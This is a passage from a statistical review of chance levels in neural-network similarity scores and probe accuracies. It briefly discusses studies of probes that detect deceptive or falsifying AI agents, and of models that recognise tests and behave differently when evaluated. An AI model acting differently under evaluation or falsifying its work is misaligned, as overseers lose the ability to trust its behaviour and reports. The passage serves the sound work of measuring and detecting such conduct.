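For narrower layers, the average squared correlation follows from the geometry of random vectors. Take d₁ perpendicular unit vectors that span the smaller subspace and project each onto the larger one. The squared canonical correlations add up to the same total as the squared lengths of these projections. Each squared coordinate of a random unit vector again averages 1/(n − 1), and the projection keeps d₂ of them. The mean squared canonical correlation of unrelated layers is therefore, on average,

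d₂ / (n − 1)

Of the two widths, only the larger affects the chance level. The formula is also exact for shuffled inputs, whatever the distribution of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared correlation equals √(d₂/d₁) times the linear CKA of the two layers after rescaling them so that every direction has equal variance. This rescaling raises the effective dimensions to d₁ and d₂, and substituting these into Shi and colleagues' formula for chance CKA gives the result above. With 1,024 inputs, two layers of width 768 and effective dimension 20 have a chance CKA of 0.02 but a chance mean squared canonical correlation of 0.75.

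The individual correlations spread widely around this average. For large unrelated matrices, the squared correlations follow the Wachter distribution. If a = d₁/(n − 1) and b = d₂/(n − 1), with a + b below 1, its upper edge is

λ₊ = (√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))²

and a minus sign between the roots gives the lower edge. Bykhovskaya and Gorin state the result for Gaussian data with any covariance. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) uses a version for independent entries that need not be Gaussian, as long as extreme values are not too common.

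For two unrelated layers of width 100 compared on 1,001 inputs, the average squared correlation is 100/1,000, or 0.1. Both roots in the formula equal 0.3, so the upper edge of the squared correlations is 0.36 and the largest correlation is near 0.6. Bykhovskaya and Gorin's formula for its fluctuations gives about 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A researcher who reports only the best-aligned direction would find a correlation of about 0.59 between unrelated layers nearly every time.

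| Inputs (n), both widths 100 | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 501 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 201 | 0.50 | 0.64 | about 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean correlation, which SVCCA reports, falls much more slowly with n than the mean square. With ten times as many inputs, the mean square falls by a factor of ten, but the mean falls by a factor of only about three. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulate 500 samples of unrelated data with widths of 100 and 150, for which the formula gives correlations between 0.12 and 0.86. They warn that high sample correlations do not imply that two datasets are dependent.

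Linear regression has the same problem when researchers measure its fit on the data they fitted it to. R² is the share of one layer's variance that weighted sums of the other layer's neurons can reproduce. For unrelated layers, its average is the predicting layer's width divided by n − 1, and it reaches 1 when that width reaches n − 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that R² is a weighted mean of squared canonical correlations, with weights closely related to those of PWCCA.

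### What truncation and weighting change

SVCCA truncates each layer to its highest-variance directions before running CCA, so the chance score depends on the number of directions kept instead of the layer's width. If 30 directions hold 99% of the variance in both layers, the mean squared correlation expected by chance with 1,024 inputs is about 0.03, even if the layers are 4,096 dimensions wide. Truncation also stops CCA from aligning the many low-variance directions that contain mostly noise.

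The number of directions SVCCA keeps depends on the variance spectrum, and a 99% variance threshold keeps far more directions than the effective dimension. Suppose the variances of a 4,096-wide layer fall as 1/i², where i is a direction's rank. The effective dimension is then 2.5, but 99% of the variance takes 60 directions. If the variances fall as 1/i, the effective dimension is 48 and 99% takes about 3,750 directions. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers with the 1/i² spectrum have a chance CKA of about 0.002 and a chance mean squared canonical correlation under SVCCA of 0.06. With the 1/i spectrum, chance CKA is still only about 0.04, but truncation removes only a small part of the at most 1,023 directions the sample allows, so most of the canonical correlations are exactly 1.

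The number of directions SVCCA keeps also changes with n. When a layer is much wider than the sample and its variance is spread evenly, the sample variance is almost equal along all n − 1 directions, so a 99% variance threshold keeps about 99% of them. Doubling the number of inputs then doubles the number of directions kept, and the chance level stays near 1 until n approaches the layer's width. Two studies that both use "SVCCA at 99%" can therefore have very different chance levels. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, and none revealed the layer structure of their image networks.

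Truncating to fewer directions can keep the chance level low. Lan and colleagues computed SVCCA scores on as few as 21 feature pairs, and the scores would all have been near 1 if they had kept most of the available directions. A single correlation between unrelated columns averages 0.18 in absolute value with 21 pairs, 0.11 with 51 and 0.05 with 228. Their average scores after shuffling were almost the same as these values, so they probably kept about one direction per model.

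For convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position of an image, the chance level depends on what the researcher counts as a sample. Raghu and colleagues treat every image position as a separate sample when comparing the same layer in two networks, and every position of every filter as a separate neuron when comparing different layers. For a layer with 128 filters at 16 × 16 positions, run on 10,000 images, the first method gives 2.56 million rows and 128 columns. The second gives 10,000 rows and 32,768 columns, which is past the point where untruncated CCA gives a perfect score. The 2.56 million rows carry less information than the same number of independent inputs, because neighbouring positions cover nearly the same part of the image.

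PWCCA's weights do not lower the chance level for Gaussian noise. If the second layer's subspace is randomly oriented, the directions of the canonical vectors within the first layer are independent of the sizes of their correlations. The weights are therefore also independent of the correlations, so the weighted mean has the same expected value as the plain mean, 0.27 in the example above.

Morcos and colleagues addressed a different problem, in which the plain mean is too low. They simulated layers of 200 neurons on 2,000 inputs. The layers shared some signal directions, and the rest were separate noise. As the share of noise directions grew, the plain mean fell, while PWCCA stayed nearly constant. This is an advantage when networks share a signal, but it does not prevent a positive score when they share nothing. When comparing networks of different widths, they controlled for layer size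 by randomly sampling 128 filters from the final layer of every network. With equal numbers of filters and equal n, the chance level is the same for every pair, so it cannot by itself produce their finding that wider networks learn more similar representations.

### How many samples are enough

Brain researchers have studied CCA's sample size requirements in more detail than machine learning researchers have, because they use CCA to relate brain scans to behaviour and each sample is a person. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated data with one known association and recorded how well CCA recovered it. Published studies typically have about 5 samples per feature, counting the features of both datasets together. If the true correlation is 0.3, CCA needs about 50 samples per feature to detect the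 association 90% of the time and keep errors in its strength and weights below 10%.

The example with two layers of width 100 and 1,001 inputs has 5 samples per feature, which is typical of these studies. At that ratio, pure noise gives a largest correlation of about 0.6, twice the true value that Helmer and colleagues assumed. At 50 samples per feature, noise gives about 0.2.

Published CCA results are consistent with this bias. Helmer and colleagues collected 100 CCA results from 31 papers and found that samples per feature alone predicted the reported correlation with an R² of 0.83, even though the papers used different datasets and kinds of measurement. Most results were compatible with true correlations from 0 to about 0.5. Selective reporting may have raised the published values further.

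Two large datasets show the effect of sample size when brain and behavioural measures are each reduced to 100 principal components. In the Human Connectome Project, with 948 people, the in-sample correlation was still falling as the sample grew, and the weights differed greatly between separate halves of the data. The Wachter formula gives a correlation of 0.61 for noise at this sample size. In the UK Biobank, with 20,000 people, in-sample and cross-validated correlations converged at about 0.5, far above the 0.14 expected from noise, and the weights were stable.

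Canonical correlation analysis can give unstable results even with a large sample. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* used data from more than 9,000 children. The leading association between brain structure and behavioural problems (canonical correlation 0.13) was statistically significant but not consistently stable or reproducible, while the one with cognitive test scores (0.21) was both stable and reproducible. Interpreting particular directions in a network requires stable canonical weights, so it may need many more inputs than only testing whether two layers are related.

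The figure of 50 samples per feature does not apply directly to neural networks. Helmer and colleagues studied the strongest correlation in data with a single shared axis, whereas SVCCA averages many correlations. Two trained networks may also share strong signals in many directions. Their work still shows that the ratio of n to width matters more than n itself. At 50 samples per feature, comparing two layers of width 4,096 without truncation (8,192 features in total) would take about 410,000 inputs.

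*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) introduced shape distances for comparing networks, which are not invariant to arbitrary linear maps. The best known, the Procrustes distance, rotates or reflects one representation to lie as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining gap. A related similarity score divides the sum of the singular values of the cross-covariance matrix by the geometric mean of the two total variances. Singular values cannot be negative, so sampling noise inflates their sum. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect as overfitting, since a rotation in many dimensions can fit accidental patterns in a small sample.

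For a layer of width d and n inputs, the error of the usual estimate of the squared distance, divided by the width, is provably at most of order d/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. In one constructed case it is of order √(d/n). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many inputs, and keeping it constant when the width doubles takes between two and four times as many. For unrelated noise with equal variance in every direction, the calculation for that case gives a similarity of about 0.85√(d/n) when n is much larger than d. With width 100 and 1,001 inputs this is 0.27, the same as the mean canonical correlation. Reducing it to 0.01 at that width would take roughly 720,000 inputs. Real layers with lower effective dimension need fewer, and in tests on two ResNet-50 image networks the size of the bias depended on how fast the variances fell off.

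Pospisil and colleagues offer a nearly unbiased estimator. It estimates sums of powers of the squared singular values without bias, then combines them in a polynomial that approximates the square root. The user sets a limit on the bias, and a tighter limit increases the variance. They tested the estimator on recordings from mouse visual cortex. When two groups of 40 neurons responded to different images, so that the true similarity was 0, the new estimator gave about 0 and the usual one was clearly too high. When they compared the same 40 neurons on repeated showings of the same images, so that the true similarity was 1, the usual estimator did better and the new one's confidence intervals covered almost the whole range. In the actual comparison of two groups, the similarity could be anywhere between 0 and 1 with 400 images, and between 0.25 and 0.75 with about 2,800.

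### Corrections and their costs

A researcher can subtract the known chance average from the mean squared correlation and rescale the result so that a perfect match still scores 1, as adjusted R² does in regression. This correction adds almost no computation, but it makes some scores negative and becomes zero divided by zero when the larger width reaches n − 1.

Held-out correlations work for any summary. The researcher finds the canonical directions on one part of the inputs and measures their correlations on another, where the correlations between unrelated layers average 0. These estimates are biased downward because noisy directions fit new data badly. Helmer and colleagues found that cross-validated correlations fall short of the true value by about as much as in-sample ones exceed it, so reporting both gives a rough range for the true value.

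Regularisation limits how far CCA can exploit low-variance directions. Canonical ridge does this by penalising large weights. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, it moves from CCA through regression to linear CKA as the penalty grows. A strong penalty therefore lowers the chance level to that of standard CKA, which is still positive, but loses CCA's invariance to linear maps. The researcher also has to choose the penalty, just as they have to choose how many principal components to keep when reducing dimensions instead. In the Human Connectome data, Helmer and colleagues obtained higher cross-validated correlations and more stable weights with 68 brain and 32 behavioural components than with 100 of each, although keeping too few components can remove the association itself.

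Shuffling the pairing of inputs and recomputing the score measures the chance level directly, including the effects of truncation and weighting. Gröger and colleagues use such shuffles to rescale scores, which brings noise scores to zero and removes SVCCA's apparent rise with model size in comparisons of vision and language models. The method requires repeating the analysis hundreds of times, and the inputs must be interchangeable, which tokens from the same text are not. It also cannot correct a saturated score, because when every shuffle gives 1, a real match cannot score any higher. A small p-value does not guarantee stable directions either, since CCA on the Human Connectome scans passed its permutation test but had unstable weights.

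## Probe accuracy with few labelled examples

Training a linear probe resembles canonical correlation analysis with a column of labels in place of the second layer, and it fails at a similar ratio of width to sample size. A probe on a layer of width d has d weights and a bias, or d + 1 parameters. Matching n labels exactly means solving n linear equations in those parameters. When n is at most d + 1, a solution exists for every possible labelling, provided the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line.

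Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how this freedom runs out as points are added. A probe with a bias term can separate

2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)]

of the 2ⁿ labellings of n points, where C(n − 1, k) counts the ways to choose k items from n − 1. As a share of all labellings, this is the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 coin tosses. In a plane, where d is 2, a line can separate any labelling of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points and exactly half of the labellings of six. In general the share reaches one half at 2(d + 1) points.

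For a layer of width 4,096, a probe can fit every labelling of 4,097 examples and half of all labellings of 8,194. The share drops from 98% at 8,000 examples to 1% at 8,400. Safety researchers usually train probes on hundreds or a few thousand examples, few enough that a probe can score 100% on its training data even with random labels.

Reducing the number of dimensions limits how many labellings a probe can fit, but a low effective dimension alone does not, because stretching or shrinking a direction leaves the set of separable labellings unchanged. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reduces activations from 2,048 dimensions to 16 principal components before fitting a probe, which can then fit every labelling of at most 17 examples and half the labellings of 34. Most researchers keep all the dimensions, penalise large weights and report accuracy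 on held-out data.

### Why held-out accuracy averages to chance

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, what a probe learns from its training examples doesn't help it label new ones. With balanced classes, its test accuracy therefore averages 50% at any width, even if it fits its training labels perfectly.

Cross-validation can push average accuracy below chance. The researcher divides the data into folds and, for each fold, trains a probe on the others and tests it on that one. If there are 50 positive and 50 negative examples and each fold holds a single example, the training data always contains 49 examples of the held-out example's class and 50 of the other. A probe that learns only which class is more common therefore gets every example wrong. Stratified folds, which keep the class proportions the same in every fold, largely remove this effect.

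Held-out accuracy therefore needs no correction for width. Its weaknesses come from how the researcher builds the test set and chooses which result to report.

### Small test sets and rare labels

On a balanced test set, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of items. That is about 7 percentage points with 50 items and 5 points with 100. About 95% of such probes therefore score between 36% and 64% on 50 items, and between 40% and 60% on 100.

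| Test items | Standard deviation | Accuracy a useless probe reaches less than 5% of the time | Average best score of 32 independent useless probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 75% | 73% |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 64% | 65% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 59% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 52.7% | 53% |

Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data because it tests on every example once. But the folds share most of their training data, so their errors are correlated and the real spread is usually wider than in the table.

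When one class is more common than the other, chance accuracy is above 50%. Kazei tested whether a model's activations just before it answers reveal whether it will refuse a question or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). The model Qwen3-1.7B confabulated in 402 of 549 such cases, so a rule that always predicts confabulation scores 73.2% without looking at the activations.

AUC avoids this problem because its chance level is 0.5 at any class ratio. Its spread, however, depends mainly on the size of the smaller class. With n₁ positive and n₂ negative test items, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of

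√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂))

When a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, the standard deviation of its AUROC is 0.018 on a test set of 500 positives and 500 negatives. With 10 positives and 990 negatives it is 0.092, the same as for a balanced test set of about 40 items.

A probe with a high AUC can also perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a monitor needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes that detect falsification by tool-using AI agents and reported an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probes caught 56.8% of the trajectories that contained falsification. With it set to flag 1%, they caught only 18.9%.

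### Copied prompts and chosen layers

Near-duplicates inflate held-out accuracy when one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set. Suppose a fifth of the test items have a close copy with the same label in the training set. A probe wide enough to memorise its training labels gets those items right and guesses the rest, so its accuracy averages 60%. On 1,000 test items, that is more than six standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance. Researchers can prevent this leakage by keeping all prompts from one template, source text or conversation in the same fold.

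Choosing the best layer inflates the score even without any leak. With 100 test items and 32 layers whose scores vary independently, the best of 32 useless probes has an average accuracy of about 60%, or about 2.07 standard deviations above chance. A single useless probe reaches 60% accuracy 3% of the time, but at least one of the 32 reaches it 60% of the time.

Real layers inflate the score less than this because their probes tend to make the same mistakes. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so neighbouring layers hold similar information. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of ρ, the inflation would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the best of 32 useless probes averages 53% instead of 60%. Correlation reduces only the inflation that comes from choosing among layers, so a lucky test set can still raise all their scores together.

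Researchers often choose more than the layer when selecting a probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the wording of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe raised AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. Some of the extra gain is presumably real, since experiments on synthetic data suggest that probes matched in advance to a known type of deception often beat the baseline too. The rest comes from choosing among 2,000 noisy scores.

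### Shuffling the labels

A label permutation test measures the chance level of a whole probing procedure. The researcher shuffles the labels across examples, trains new probes, chooses the best layer and settings by the original rule, and records the held-out score. Several hundred repetitions give the null distribution. If the researcher shuffles only after choosing the layer, the null distribution doesn't include the inflation from that choice. Kazei's shuffled data show that an advantage of about one percentage point over a text-only baseline is no evidence of a signal. One reason is that the probe's score comes from the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's comes from the best of four.

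Ordinary label shuffling does not detect leakage from near-duplicate prompts split between the training and test sets. It labels each copy separately, so memorising one copy's label gives the probe almost no help with the other. The shuffled scores therefore stay at chance, while the real score benefits from the leak. Giving all copies of an item the same random label keeps that benefit in the null baseline.

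### Control tasks and description length

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a baseline of this second kind. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same every time the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

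| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so Hewitt and Liang recommended simpler probes. ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

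Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorise, which is different from chance. With about 950,000 word occurrences in the training data and 1,024 dimensions in each ELMo layer, a linear probe could do little better than always guessing the most common tag if every occurrence had its own random tag. It reaches 71.2% because each word keeps the same tag wherever it appears, and the same words recur in the test data. Low selectivity therefore does not mean that a real score is close to chance. For example, a network with one hidden layer had a selectivity of −0.7 at predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, but its accuracy was 92.3%, far above chance.

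The score also depends on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the classifier with a prompt and still reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks that nothing in the representation helps predict random labels. Representations encode word identity, which is easier to read from some layers than others. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scores 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and about 65% with its second.

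Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a good probe need not be simple. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations hold about a label, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has merely learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy. They also prove that BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about the label as the original sentence does, assuming no two sentences produce the same activations, so the amount of information alone cannot show what the model has contributed. When they compared BERT with a control that keeps only the identity of each word, BERT gave higher estimates for part of speech in just five of eleven languages.

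Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard the labels are to learn as well as how accurately a probe predicts them. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. In their online code, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a probe and a training method. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and both train the probe on them. They then use the probe's predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are sent. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label, so a probe that learns from few examples produces a short code.

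With two balanced classes, labels unrelated to the activations take at least one bit each to encode on average, which gives the method a simple null baseline. Overconfidence increases the code length, since a label to which the probe assigned a probability of 1% takes 6.6 bits. This makes the code length informative for small datasets, where wide probes easily become overconfident.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger probe. On ELMo's bottom layer, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%). But the description length was about 302 kilobits for the control task's random tags and only 173 for the real ones. Accuracy on this layer was higher for the control task in eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. Description length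 also separates trained networks from random ones better than accuracy does. This matters because a sentiment probe scores above chance even on a randomly initialised BERT, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows.

Control tasks remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so the null baseline keeps the differences in success rate between positions. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

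### What the words of a prompt already reveal

Recent probes for hazards, deception and similar properties usually score far above chance. Their accuracy could still come from prompt wording that reveals the label, which shuffling the labels cannot test. A text-only baseline tests this by training a simple classifier on the prompts without any activations. The usual version uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each prompt and gives rare words more weight.

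In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B to detect medical messages that need action. They used 400 cases and five-fold cross-validation at 28 layers, each 3,584 dimensions wide. The probe at the best layer reached an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers identified 45% of the hazards. They describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

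Chance cannot explain the AUC. With 144 hazards and 256 harmless cases, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of only 0.03. But the paper gives no text-only baseline for the probe, and there are two reasons to expect a strong one. First, a probe on the lowest layer already reaches 0.96, and its activations, averaged over the whole message, probably reflect little more than which words occur. Second, the cases come from two sources with very different hazard rates. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 hazards, and the other 200 are real patient messages with only 12 hazards. A classifier that used only the source would have an AUC of 0.83.

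The 53-point gap is also flawed because it is an AUC minus a detection rate, and the two are on different scales. Basu and colleagues found that a better method of reading the model's answers raised its detection rate to 73%.

Kazei's study shows how much a text-only baseline can change the conclusion. It uses 784 questions, five-fold cross-validation and four baselines that use only the prompt or facts about it, including TF-IDF and a label for the question's expected difficulty. A probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly beat the strongest baseline by 2.4 points, or about 19 questions, which is within the variation between folds. On obscure questions, it scored 2.5 points below the baseline. The probe that separates refusals from confabulations beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 points, about four times the standard deviation between folds. Kazei traces part of this signal to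 the model preparing to open its answer with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff".

The questions come from templates, so near-duplicates may appear in both training and test folds. The text-only baselines use the same folds and would also gain from the duplicates, so the comparison between probe and baseline is more reliable than the probe's raw accuracy.

The weak result for correctness does not hold for every model. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe beat the baseline by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and by 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. When applied across datasets without retraining, the Llama probe kept about 81% of its margin over a rule that always predicts the more common class.

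The strength of a text-only baseline also depends on the concept and the number of labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak attempts, which often contain distinctive words. On sentiment it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe, because word counts ignore how words combine in phrases like "not bad". On toxicity, TF-IDF scored 0.90 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.84 with 500, so a fair comparison uses the same number of labels for the baseline and the probe.

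Classifiers trained on activations can outperform text-only classifiers when tested on a new kind of data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained both kinds on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, where the text-only classifier did clearly worse. Words that identify a class in one dataset may be absent from another.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

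Safety tests are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct can distinguish testing from deployment. For each of six training sets, they computed the difference between the average testing and deployment activations at each of the model's 80 layers, which gave 480 probes of width 8,192. For each training set, they chose the layer with the highest AUC on test and deployment prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, then reported the AUC on those same prompts. The two highest AUCs were 0.829 and 0.816.

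This choice inflates the scores, but probably not by much. Even with only 100 test prompts, half of each kind, the best of 80 independent useless probes would score about 0.64 on average. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the second probe, which they used in later experiments, with a random direction (0.517), prompt length (0.584) and a count of special characters (0.598). They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. But these baselines are weak, since each uses a random direction or a single property of the text. When they inspected the prompts, they found that those classified as tests often had more formatting, and that the probe mistook ordinary maths questions for tests.

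In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested how formatting affects probes for evaluation awareness. Devbunova trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose width is 4,096, to separate 1,076 benchmark questions from 1,076 user prompts of matched length. A probe of this width can fit any labelling of 2,152 examples. At layer 24, the probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the user prompts as evaluation. After Devbunova rewrote user prompts as multiple-choice or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect.

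Devbunova then trained a second probe on both formats in both classes, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts. This suggests that the activations carry information beyond format, but two problems weaken the evidence. All the deployment prompts came from one collection of user conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the probe could have learned to recognise the collection. The rewritten prompts also share their content with the originals, so unless the split kept each pair together, the training data would have contained near-duplicates of the test prompts.

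The study used a different model and trained its probes on different contrasts, so it does not overturn Nguyen and colleagues' result. It mainly shows that a probe can separate two datasets almost perfectly and still fail to measure the property they were chosen for. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reduces this risk by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in task, style and length, and testing it on four separate datasets. The prompts in each pair still differ in wording, sometimes through an explicit mention of a test, so a text-only baseline would be useful there too.

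### Sparse-autoencoder probes against ordinary ones

Probes that use sparse-autoencoder features need a further baseline, an ordinary probe on the same activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, whose width is 3,584. They expected the features to help most when labels were scarce, because a probe that chooses among a few meaningful features has less room to overfit.

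They varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples. An ordinary linear probe can fit any labelling of a training set this small, so training accuracy could not show which method was better. They therefore chose the best method for each dataset by its AUC on validation data, then measured that method's AUC on separate test data. They did this once with five standard methods to choose from, and once with sparse-autoencoder probes added.

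Kantamneni and colleagues selected among methods using separate validation data, so adding a method could lower test performance if it did well on the validation data by luck. If they had selected by test score, adding methods could never have lowered the result, even if the new methods were useless. With plentiful, balanced data, they selected a sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding these probes gave no meaningful improvement with scarce labels or unbalanced classes either. With deliberately corrupted labels, the validation data were unreliable too, so they compared a sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression on the activations, and again found no advantage.

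## Chance levels for overlap between neighbours, subspaces, features and circuits

Kantamneni and colleagues judged sparse-autoencoder features by how well a probe could use them. Other studies test whether the features, neurons, directions or circuits found in one model, training run or topic also appear in another. Their scores are based on counts of shared members or on angles, so their chance levels follow from combinatorics and geometry.

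### Shared neighbours and shared edges

Suppose two unrelated networks each list the k nearest neighbours of the same input, chosen from the other n − 1 inputs. Each neighbour on the first list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the second. The lists therefore share k²/(n − 1) members on average, and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which divides this count by k, averages

k/(n − 1)

With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.0098. The formula does not depend on width, which makes the score attractive for comparing vision and language models of different sizes. Gröger and colleagues also derive the spread. In this example, the standard deviation of the score for a single input is 0.031. If the 1,024 inputs were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be only 0.001, and a score of 0.02 would be far above chance.

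The proof uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many members two random sets have in common. Sets of a and b members, drawn from the same N items, share ab/N on average. The same formula applies to circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections (edges) that researchers identify as carrying out a task. Two random circuits of 100 edges each, out of 1,000, share 10 edges on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The Jaccard score divides the number of shared edges by the number in either circuit, which gives 10/190, or about 0.05. Chance overlap grows quickly with circuit size. Two random circuits of 500 edges share 250 on average, for a Jaccard score of about 0.33.

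### Directions and subspaces

The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, for the same reason that the squared correlation of two unrelated columns averages 1/(n − 1). The cosine itself averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.036 at width 768 and 0.014 at width 5,120.

Subspace overlap extends this to several directions at once. To compute it for two k-dimensional subspaces, we project k perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace onto the other and average the squared lengths of the projections. Each projection keeps k of the d coordinates, so for random subspaces its squared length averages k/d, and so does the overlap. This gives the 0.00078 for two 4-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional layer.

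Some studies average the cosines of the principal angles instead of their squares, which gives much higher chance levels. For large random subspaces, the mean cosine is about 0.85√(k/d). *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) compared 8-dimensional subspaces in a network of width 128. There, the mean squared cosine expected by chance is 0.06, but the expected mean cosine is 0.21, and the paper's random subspaces had a mean cosine of 0.211. An overlap of 0.2 can therefore be at the chance level in one study and about 250 times chance in another.

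### The best of many matches

Researchers usually test whether a feature recurs in a second dictionary by looking for the most similar feature there, which raises the chance level. If the second dictionary holds 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, their cosines with a given feature have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.036. The highest of 16,384 draws from a normal distribution lies just under four standard deviations above the mean, so the best match has a cosine of about 0.14 even though the dictionaries share no features.

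| Unrelated items | Width 128 | Width 768 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the cosine of two directions | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Cosine of the best match among 16,384 directions | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Overlap of two 4-dimensional subspaces | 0.031 | 0.0052 | 0.0010 |

All three values fall as the layer gets wider, whereas the standard CKA of isotropic noise rises. Dictionary size matters less than layer width. Doubling the dictionary to 32,768 features raises the best match at width 768 only from 0.14 to 0.15. Ignoring the sign of the cosine raises it by the same amount, because each candidate then has two chances to match.

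How much this inflation distorts a result depends on the summary statistic. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three: the average cosine of the best matches, the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, and the share that also passes a stricter test on both encoder and decoder. At width 768, two unrelated dictionaries of 16,384 features would score about 0.15 on the first and essentially 0 on the other two.

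The matching rule can matter too. If each feature is paired with its best match, several features may share the same one, so some studies use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the two rules and found nearly the same set of matched features (Jaccard score 0.978).

### Neurons and features that recur across models

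Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to the same text in models trained from different random starting points. They ran five GPT2-medium models on 100 million tokens, correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in each of the others, and kept the highest correlation. With so many tokens, the highest correlation that sampling noise alone would produce among 98,304 unrelated neurons is below 0.001. But neurons in a layer also share broad patterns of activity, so a high correlation may not be specific to one neuron.

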